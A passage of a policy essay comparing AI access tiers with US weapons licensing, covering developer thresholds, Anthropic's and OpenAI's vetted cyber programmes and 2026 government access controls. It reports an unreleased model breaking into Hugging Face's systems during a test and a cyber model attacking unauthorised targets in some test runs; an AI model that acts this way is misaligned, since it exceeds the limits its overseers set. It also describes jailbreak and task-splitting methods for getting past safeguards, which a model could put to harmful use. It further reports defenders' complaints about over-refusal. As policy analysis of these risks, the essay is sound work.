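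This kind of caution still depends on the developer suspecting the right model. In 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief scientist told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had not been running its new monitoring on that model because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for its most capable training runs, although it adds about 20 percent to the computing bill. The company also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building.

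Crossing a threshold mostly changes what the developer has to do, not who may use the model, whereas the NFA restricts buyers. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs strong safeguards before release. At the Critical level, the company is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical and that its new safeguards were sufficient, and two days later it released the model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

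Access rules do appear in a few places. Anthropic's plan for the risk from known biological and chemical weapons includes filters that apply by default and "access controls for trusted users", who can get exemptions. OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Both companies restricted some of a model's capabilities and left the rest generally available.

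Anthropic also restricts some abilities outside its threshold policy. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends the company's filters to prevent users from finding new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography. This category is closer to a weapon class than "cyber" as a whole is, because it covers one dangerous activity and excludes ordinary security work.

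The AI research thresholds fit the weapons template worst. Anthropic's threshold measures the speed of progress across models. If effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year (threefold from more computing and threefold from better methods), it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed, as much as in two normal years. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A safety report dated the day before had concluded, with stated uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

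Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a model and the other a trend. The trend was also very close to the threshold. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR, an independent evaluation group that saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. The November decision rests on forecasts that outsiders mostly can't see. A threshold like this may justify supervising a company, but it can't be used to sort users into tiers, because the risk comes from what the developer does with its own models and there is no customer to check.

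### One model in every tier

An M16 is a machine gun however its owner uses it. Astra can write a poem, repair a hospital's server or break into it, so a law that classified whole models would have to put Astra in the open, licensed and closed tiers at once. If the law classified models by the most dangerous thing they can do, people would need a licence to get help with a poem. If it classified them by their most common use, Astra would be freely available even though it can break into a hospital's server. This is the main conceptual objection to the template, and better tests would not answer it.

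The best reply is that the tier should depend on the capability a particular user can reach. An ordinary Astra subscriber and a vetted defender use the same weights, but OpenAI's safeguards allow them different outputs. OpenAI notes that its published cyber results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default settings. The law could treat these two levels of access as separate products in different tiers. It already treats dynamite and a farmer's ammonium nitrate differently, even though ammonium nitrate can be used to make dynamite.

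On this reply, testers should evaluate the model together with its safeguards, its tools and the computing time a user can buy. A model can do more when it can run code, or when it can think for an hour instead of a second. Testers also have to count what users can get through jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but some attempts still got through, and a real attacker can keep trying. If jailbreaks reliably unlock a restricted capability, ordinary subscribers can use it despite the restriction. When a company releases a model's weights, users can reach all of its capabilities.

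Assigning a tier is harder when someone splits a task into harmless-looking parts. Suppose an intruder with an ordinary account wants to break into a hospital's records system. The model would probably refuse to plan the attack, so the intruder asks in one conversation what a piece of server software does, in another why it crashes on certain inputs, and in a third how to automate a task across many machines. Programmers ask such questions every day. If the tier depends on each answer taken separately, all three requests belong in the open tier, even though the answers together give the intruder an attack that belongs in the closed one.

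Classifying by the capability a user can reach is the right approach, because it takes in the whole attack rather than its separate parts. It is hard to enforce, since a filter that reads one message at a time will miss an attack spread across several. OpenAI has been improving its safeguards' ability to take account of earlier conversations, and it monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk. These measures help against a careless intruder but do little against one who uses several accounts or several companies' models.

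People can misuse models by splitting a task between them, even when each model is reasonably safe alone. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to Claude 3 Opus, which was strong and well guarded, and the easy but openly harmful parts to Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model. Together the models produced vulnerable code in 43 percent of attempts, while neither exceeded 3 percent alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a biological version, in which a powerful agent lacks secret information about pathogens but a much weaker model has it. Testing each model separately would miss the risk from combining them.

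Gun law has the same problem with parts, but it can ban conversion devices because they have hardly any other use. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to tie the tier to a step that is both essential and hard to get elsewhere. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons roughly does this, since it depends on whether a model can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier. Discovering an unknown flaw in a well-protected browser is another such step. An attacker can't easily break it into questions that a weak model could answer, and a developer can restrict it without restricting all programming.

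The approach fails when the scarce step looks innocent, as it did in the experiment with Claude 3 Opus, because the developer has no suspicious request to filter. It can only restrict the step for everyone, ask users who they are and what they are working on, or accept the risk. The developer can use a definition of the capability to identify what to worry about, but would have to rely mostly on rules about who the user is and what the purpose is.

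### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that frontier AI regulation should not be based on either models or uses. Regulating models raises all the measurement problems above and misses dangers outside the model, such as a company's failure to protect a secret training method or vet its staff. Regulating uses comes too late for some risks. If training has made a model deceptive, its users are poorly placed to notice, and some may be victims themselves. Regulating uses also requires legislators to foresee how people will use a technology that changes every few months.

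Their example of an overly broad use rule is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on algorithmic discrimination. It covered any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans, healthcare and other services. On a plain reading, an employer who asked a chatbot to help draft a job advertisement might have had to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment. Still, HB 1709 is a weak argument against purpose rules like those in weapons law. Congress banned biological agents "for use as a weapon" without requiring paperwork from everyone who owns lab equipment, and an AI rule limited to mass-casualty weapons could be just as narrow.

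They propose regulating the developer as a company instead. Their sample text would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change constantly and can suddenly become dangerous because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense for the law to approve drugs one at a time. Spending is also fairly easy to audit, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. Later in 2025, California moved partway toward this approach by combining its compute threshold with a revenue test.

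A spending threshold can also miss risky models. A firm that spent $50 million on a specialised protein-design model would fall below the $1 billion trigger, however useful the model was to someone designing a toxin. So would a company that cheaply adapted another developer's open-weight model. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly anticipate this, since they set narrow systems aside and leave a smaller role for rules on models and their uses.

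The more serious limit for a tiered scheme is that a rule about developers doesn't determine which customers may have which capabilities. Such a rule could make the other thresholds more reliable, because a supervisor with access to a company's test results, forecasts and security arrangements could check how the company applies a word like "significantly". But the scheme would still need those thresholds, just as explosives regulators, who license companies and inspect their magazines, still need a list of what counts as an explosive.

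## Access tiers that AI companies already run

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already sort customers into tiers for one group of capabilities, finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's public models block most cyber work because the same skills can be used to repair software or break into it, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A trusted access programme lifts some of those blocks for people whose identity and work the company has checked.

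### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model good enough at hacking to raise fears that it could break into software before anyone had secured it. Anthropic did not release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing that later grew to about 200 members. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to fix their systems before attackers got an equally capable model.

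Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 are so far rated critical or high severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the data comes from a survey of only some partners.

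A discovered flaw remains open until someone repairs it. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and the experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* consider repair the real bottleneck. The number of flaws found is good evidence that defenders can use such a model, but much weaker evidence that withholding it from everyone else was worthwhile, since nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would have found with it.

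Glasswing's restrictions were meant to give defenders time to prepare and then loosen, which is unusual in weapons law. Congress, for example, did not intend the federal registration of machine guns as a temporary measure. Anthropic soon released Claude Fable 5, which made the Mythos model publicly available with filters that block cyber work useful to attackers.

In August Anthropic also began to offer some of the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards something harmful. A business customer can therefore have Mythos 5 scan its own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but can't use the scanner to request an attack. Explosives law allows a similar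 arrangement, in which a landowner who wants a boulder removed can hire a licensed blaster instead of handling dynamite. A list of flaws in someone else's code could help an attacker, but Anthropic limits the scans to code that the customer owns.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had loosened safeguards on its less capable models for vetted security teams. The resulting Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. All three include Mythos models, so the higher tiers differ by allowing approved users to do riskier work. The details below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

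| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
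| Main proof | Identity and a description of the work | Evidence of an established testing team | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual who wants Defense Access, such as a volunteer who maintains an open-source program, needs a paid account, a passport or similar document, and possibly a live selfie. A company must give its legal name, address and registration number. Organisations must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace the keys to their accounts at least every seven days. Anthropic will tighten both requirements on 15 December.

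Red Team Access is for people who can prove that their job is to attack systems with permission. A testing firm can qualify with a single credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a document from a recent job, such as a redacted report. A bank's in-house team must show that the bank runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test in advance. All applicants attest that they run background checks, use devices the organisation controls, and restrict outgoing network connections.

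Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, and existing Glasswing members move into this tier. Running a power station isn't enough to qualify, because most people who defend power stations can do their work with Defense Access.

An organisation can add users without applying again, but in the two upper tiers those users must belong to the team named in its application. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its cap loses access in every workspace until it is back under the cap.

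Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems and independent research for bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws. A firm that wants to use the model for clients must get each service approved separately. Its clients may receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but may not prompt the model or see its raw answers. These rules restrict both what the model is used for and who uses it, and they keep an approved firm from reselling its access to people whom Anthropic has not checked.

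In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last ban catches only people who reveal their intent. The others are more useful because they mostly concern the act, so a professional can't get around them with a plausible excuse.

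Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, but some organisations are exempt and can use the programme for internal work with no data retained. If one of them came under suspicion, Anthropic would have no stored conversations to review.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's own programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. OpenAI uses filters to screen requests about hacking to its general models, and also trains the models to decline some of these requests. When the tiers opened, Daybreak Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's main model. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to decline less often.

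In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports testing how much this mattered. It gave the models advanced requests, such as getting past a login check or turning an ordinary account into an administrator's, and counted how many they completed.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
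| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For work of this kind, Blue made almost no difference, because Sol kept refusing even without the filters. One request was for a program that bypasses the prompts protecting a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it. Blue's score of 2.0 percent doesn't make it useless, because it is meant for milder work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware.

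The test measured compliance, and the two models were much closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working attacks in one set of tasks, but Sol wrote better reports on the flaws it found and did best on a harder set of attacks under the standard time limit. Most of the gap between 2 and 95 percent therefore came from what OpenAI had trained each model to refuse. That fits with assigning tiers to levels of access instead of to whole models. It also means a reliable jailbreak of Sol would give an ordinary subscriber much of what a Red customer gets.

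OpenAI released a stronger specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. It is a version of Astra that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, whereas it rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. A July study with Sol had produced less than a fifth as many Linux attacks. To use these attacks, an attacker would first need an ordinary account on the machine, but could then take complete control of it.

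*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security lab, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to the Astra model that anyone can use, except on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests.

Even Red customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and their API requests normally have to come from an approved network. OpenAI planned to open the model to all Red customers over the following weeks. Individuals can't apply for Red, but they can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect the account with a physical security key.

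OpenAI sets safeguards separately for each model in each tier. Under its published rules for applicants, Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but the ordinary safeguards on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and only Red members get looser safeguards on those two models. OpenAI is letting some Blue members test a less restricted Astra and wants to extend this to the rest. Until it does, the other Blue members have special access only to older or weaker models, even though the tier's purpose hasn't changed. If a law defined its tiers in general terms, someone would still have to decide which safeguards each tier gets for every new model.

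Checking customers does not stop a model from attacking the wrong target on its own, a risk that gun law has little need to address because guns do not choose their targets. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. In the test OpenAI built for this, which Riley describes, the model gets a hard assignment alongside other services that are deliberately easy to hack. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something outside its assignment in 5.51 percent of runs, compared with 0.07 percent for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations once it added the instructions. The improvement is large, though a model may behave worse on a real network than in a test.

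In September, Google introduced Fairwind, a similar scheme for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Later that month, it launched its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, in a version without the cyber guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

### Complaints from defenders

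These tiers could hurt small defenders most. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) accepts that restricting the model is practical, but objects that it protects companies able to afford expensive compliance contracts. Those companies depend on open-source projects that have no security budget, and their maintainers have to deal with whatever the automated tools find.

The complaint is too broad for the lower tiers, since a lone maintainer can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which includes Mythos, or for Daybreak Blue. It is fair for the upper tiers, because a maintainer who wants to write a full attack to assess a flaw's severity can't get Red Team Access or Daybreak Red as an individual, however good their record.

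Both companies have responded mainly with money and services. Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, and now offers open-source projects regular free scans. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. This will help, but credits pay for the use of Claude, not for volunteers' time, and free scans can add to a backlog of repairs that is already too long. Anthropic had also given $4 million directly to open-source security organisations through Glasswing, which is closer to what overworked maintainers need.

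Another complaint is that the safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had built for vetted users, failed to complete more than two-fifths of the requests in OpenAI's test, and security researchers complained. OpenAI responded by training the next model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said it took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its announcement, so it is better evidence of what the model can do than of what a typical customer gets. Anthropic still warns approved users that its filters may block work their tier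 allows.

Reviews can also be slow. Anthropic acknowledges that high demand is pushing decisions on Red Team Access past the two-week target. Applicants who qualify for Defense Access receive it while they wait, which is sensible because that tier already covers the response to an attack in progress. Under the NFA, the buyer of a machine gun gets no interim access while waiting for ATF approval.

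These complaints all concern people whom the tiers wrongly keep out or slow down. To judge how often the tiers wrongly let people in, a regulator would want to know how many approved users had attacked someone without permission. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides for applicants describe monitoring and limits on use but don't give that number. A low number wouldn't settle the matter either, since monitoring may miss a careful intruder. Researchers studying machine gun misuse can at least start from bodies and recovered weapons, but the victim of a computer break-in may never learn that it happened or which model the intruder used.

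### Trusted access in biology

Anthropic keeps its safeguards for biological research in place in all three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, so approval for cyber work does not loosen restrictions on biology. Its safety policy allows exemptions from its biological filters under a separate arrangement. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program to give vetted customers a less restricted model for work in areas such as biodefence.

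The cyber programmes are only a partial guide for biology. A security tester's work is legitimate when the system's owner has agreed to it, and the owner can confirm this in writing. A laboratory studying how a virus could spread more easily has no equivalent owner who can consent, because the risk falls on the public. An AI company would have to rely on the institution's own safety review and on whether the project makes sense.

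Biology is easier in another respect, at least in the United States, because an AI company could ask for a laboratory's select agent registration instead of judging a firm's reputation by certificates and conference talks. The company would still need another way to vet groups that work only on computers, since they have no agents to register.

Defense Access for individuals would be a poor template for the more dangerous parts of biology. An identity document and a description of someone's work may be enough for analysing malware, where an error can be harmful but the victim can usually restore the system. They are weak protection against someone who needs only one good answer about a pathogen. Supplying results without access to the model might work better there. For example, a service could return a candidate vaccine without letting the customer ask which mutations would defeat it. But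 that would not help vaccine designers who need the list of mutations.

### A machine gun and Red Team Access compared

Red Team Access is the best match for the NFA's middle tier. Both give people who pass a check access to something dangerous, and both involve more paperwork than an ordinary purchase.

| Feature | Registered machine gun | Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | ATF takes the buyer's fingerprints and photograph and runs an FBI background check | Anthropic verifies the organisation and the applicant; the organisation attests to background checks on its staff |
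| Stated purpose | The form has long asked for a reason, but "all lawful purposes" is enough | The applicant describes its security work and proves that it does such work |
| Record | One entry in a federal register for each gun, with nothing about its use | Anthropic keeps data on use, unless the organisation has an exemption |
| Transfer | The owner can sell the gun with ATF's approval and a $200 tax | The organisation can add people from the named team, but needs separate approval to serve customers |
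| Revocation | The government generally has to show that the owner may no longer have the gun | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time |
| Appeal | The buyer can challenge a mistaken background check with the FBI and then in court | The applicant can apply to Anthropic again after seven days |
| Penalty | Up to ten years in prison for an unregistered gun | Removal from the programme; computer-crime law still covers break-ins |

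ATF's identity check for guns is stricter than Anthropic's for model access, because ATF examines each buyer while Anthropic largely trusts an approved organisation to vet its own people. For explosives, ATF checks an organisation's employees itself. Anthropic can confirm some security settings from its own console, such as whether an account still uses old keys, but the console doesn't show whether a firm did its background checks.

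The AI programme is deliberately much more demanding. Under federal law, an interest in machine guns is a good enough reason for a collector to acquire one, but a hobbyist's interest would not be enough to qualify for Red Team Access.

After approving a customer, Anthropic can examine how they use the model and cut off access within moments, which no gun regulator can do. ATF doesn't find out when an owner fires a registered machine gun, and if the owner becomes dangerous, someone has to go and collect it. Being able to monitor use and withdraw access makes it safer to approve a doubtful applicant, because a mistake is easier to correct. But withdrawing access doesn't recover an exploit the customer has already saved, and usage records may not show whether a server's owner agreed to a test. An in-house team only has to confirm in general that its tests are authorised.

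A removal also covers less than a gun conviction, which bars a person from buying from any gun shop in the country. A firm that Anthropic expels can still apply to Daybreak, and neither company's applicant guide mentions warning the other.

Lying to get access also carries a weaker threat of punishment with AI than with guns. A buyer who lies on a gun shop's form risks prison for the lie alone. Someone who exaggerates their credentials to Anthropic mainly risks losing their account, unless they go on to break into a system or the deception amounts to fraud.

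The companies also have far more discretion than ATF, which needs legal grounds to turn a buyer down. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees policy violations. OpenAI considers, among other things, how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, and warns that even a signed contract doesn't guarantee access. New York similarly required people to show a special need before it would license them to carry handguns, until the Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Bruen*. A private company choosing its customers does not face that constitutional test.

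Discretion lets a company turn away an applicant who has the right documents but seems suspicious, which a rule-bound agency often can't do. It also lets the company favour large customers, or refuse a researcher who has embarrassed it, without having to defend the decision to outsiders. A gun buyer whom the FBI has confused with a felon of the same name can demand the reason for the refusal and challenge it in court, whereas a testing firm that Anthropic has misjudged can send better evidence a week later, but Anthropic itself makes the new decision.

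## Who would license access, and who may hold the most capable systems

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose the customers for their restricted models. That month the federal government began making some of these choices, although Congress had passed no law on the subject.

### The executive order

Officials had been worried since April, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, recalled that Dario Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks complained that the claim had put everyone on edge but conceded that it was partly true, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

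Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still under development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", which officials can help choose. The order sets no conditions for release to the public.

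The length of the government's access period was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily, and under one clause this part of the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

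On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter with instructions to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

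The letter was an export control directive. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is presumably why the directive applied inside Anthropic's own offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier use of export controls like it (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

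A rule about who may have access only works if the supplier knows who its customers are. A gun shop checks the buyer's identification and records their citizenship on a form, but many people sign up for an AI service with little more than an email address. The citizenship rule also suited its purpose badly, because the government was worried about a jailbreak, which an American could use as easily as a foreigner.

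The letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had so far described the jailbreak only verbally, and that it essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to Amazon researchers, who had used the method to find several vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

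Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, came to a similar view. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the directive. He added that if the administration wanted to beat China in AI, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", as quoted in the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

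The government could reply that on 12 June it had a new report about a three-day-old model and couldn't know whether the same method would unlock the model's much more dangerous abilities. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that worked broadly. That uncertainty would justify a pause of a few days while experts checked, but it is a weaker reason for keeping Fable offline until July, since the comparison with other models was quick to make.

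Unexpectedly, the less guarded model came back first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos for "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Fortune (2026) described. Fable, the version with more safeguards, returned only on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the controls. Officials were evidently more comfortable with known users of a less guarded model than with unknown users of a well-guarded one. Weapons law similarly relies on checking the owner and hardly at all on limiting what the gun can do.

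To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. DW reported that Lutnick cited commitments of this kind in his letter lifting the restrictions. A company with its main product offline would struggle to refuse such terms, even when they are sensible.

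Anthropic and its partners also proposed scoring how serious a jailbreak is by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first. A licensing law would need some standard like this for recalls, because almost every model has some jailbreak and an agency could otherwise withdraw any licence it liked.

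### A customer list for GPT-5.6 Sol

When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, it limited the model to about 20 customers at the administration's request. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government approved each customer individually. OpenAI had concluded that Sol did not reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber ability. It accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wide release, but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

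Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who was co-writing an AI bill, objected to the method: "No law. No process. No oversight." The executive order had described a process, but it included no request that developers clear a customer list before release. Such a request is also hard to decline when the government has just taken a rival's product off the market.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Sol, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July with the administration's approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process a "collaborative back and forth". He also confirmed that the company was still discussing a possible government shareholding, according to Quartz (2026). A shareholding would be a serious problem for a licensing system, because it would give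 the government a financial reason to clear OpenAI's models quickly and to take longer over Anthropic's.

The government kept its role after wider release. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cited a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed official approval. Quartz (2026) added that a new programme called Gold Eagle would give a central body the power to approve partners. The White House still called participation voluntary. By October, Anthropic was openly reviewing applications for its highest cyber tier together with the government.

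On 4 August the White House presented its finished framework to the leading AI companies, but has no plans to publish it (Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds are, or who the trusted partners are. Test questions should stay secret because developers could train their models to pass, but that reason doesn't apply to the thresholds. Congress published the definition of a machine gun in 1934, and a small AI developer similarly needs published thresholds to know whether its next model will require a month of government testing.

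### What the law allows

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how a federal approval scheme for AI would fare in court. The main constitutional concern it identifies is prior restraint, which means stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, but they are more tolerant of a licensing system that has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and that makes the government justify a refusal.

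The June decisions would do badly by these standards. The NSA's threshold is secret. The decisions were fairly quick, at 18 days for Fable and 13 for the public release of Sol, but the government had no deadline. Export control law exempts most decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review. The government also did not have to justify its decision first, so Anthropic had to take its models offline because of a letter that gave no details, then satisfy officials before it could restore them. A machine gun buyer is in a much clearer position, since ATF works from a public definition and can refuse only on legal grounds.

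The First Amendment may protect only some of what a licensing rule would cover. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and courts treated its readable source code as speech. Mark and Scher think training algorithms resemble that code, because engineers read and discuss them. Model weights are probably not protected, because they instruct a machine and mean almost nothing to a person. The First Amendment probably does protect a model's answers, either as the user's speech or as something the public has a right to hear.

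Under that distinction, a rule about who may download weights would be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, but a rule that a hosted model may not explain how to culture a pathogen restricts speech because of its content. To defend the second rule, the government would have to show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule goes little further than necessary. Mark and Scher expect rules against helping people make bioweapons to have a good chance of passing that test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent.

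Secrecy orders for AI research would face a higher legal bar. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the controlling test was whether publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the design of a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A closed tier for AI would therefore be easier to defend if it covered access to working systems but not published science.

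A licensing agency also needs authority from Congress. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required Congress to clearly authorise an agency before it decides a question of great economic or political importance, and AI plainly is one. CAISI is part of an institute that sets voluntary standards and cannot punish anyone. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his AI order in 2023, is meant to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher consider it a risky basis for keeping a product off the market.

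They concluded in September 2025 that approval regulation was not workable under existing agency powers. Nine months later the Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect. Anthropic complied and the controls ended within three weeks, so the episode didn't show whether such controls would survive a lawsuit. Export controls are also a poor foundation for domestic tiers, because they can keep a model from a French engineer in California but have no obvious application to an American who wants to use it in the United States.

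Even with a new law, an agency could be too slow to keep up with new AI systems. White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 and sometimes 180, and a final review can take another 90. If both reviews took the full 90 days, a rule would need between seven months and a year, not counting the time to write it. By comparison, OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after Sol's general release. Congress can waive some of these steps, and agencies can skip public comment for good cause. ATF's interim explosives rule of 2003 is an encouraging precedent. Congress could also put the principles in an AI statute and let the agency update test scores and other technical details by a faster procedure.

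### Bills in Congress and the European Union's power

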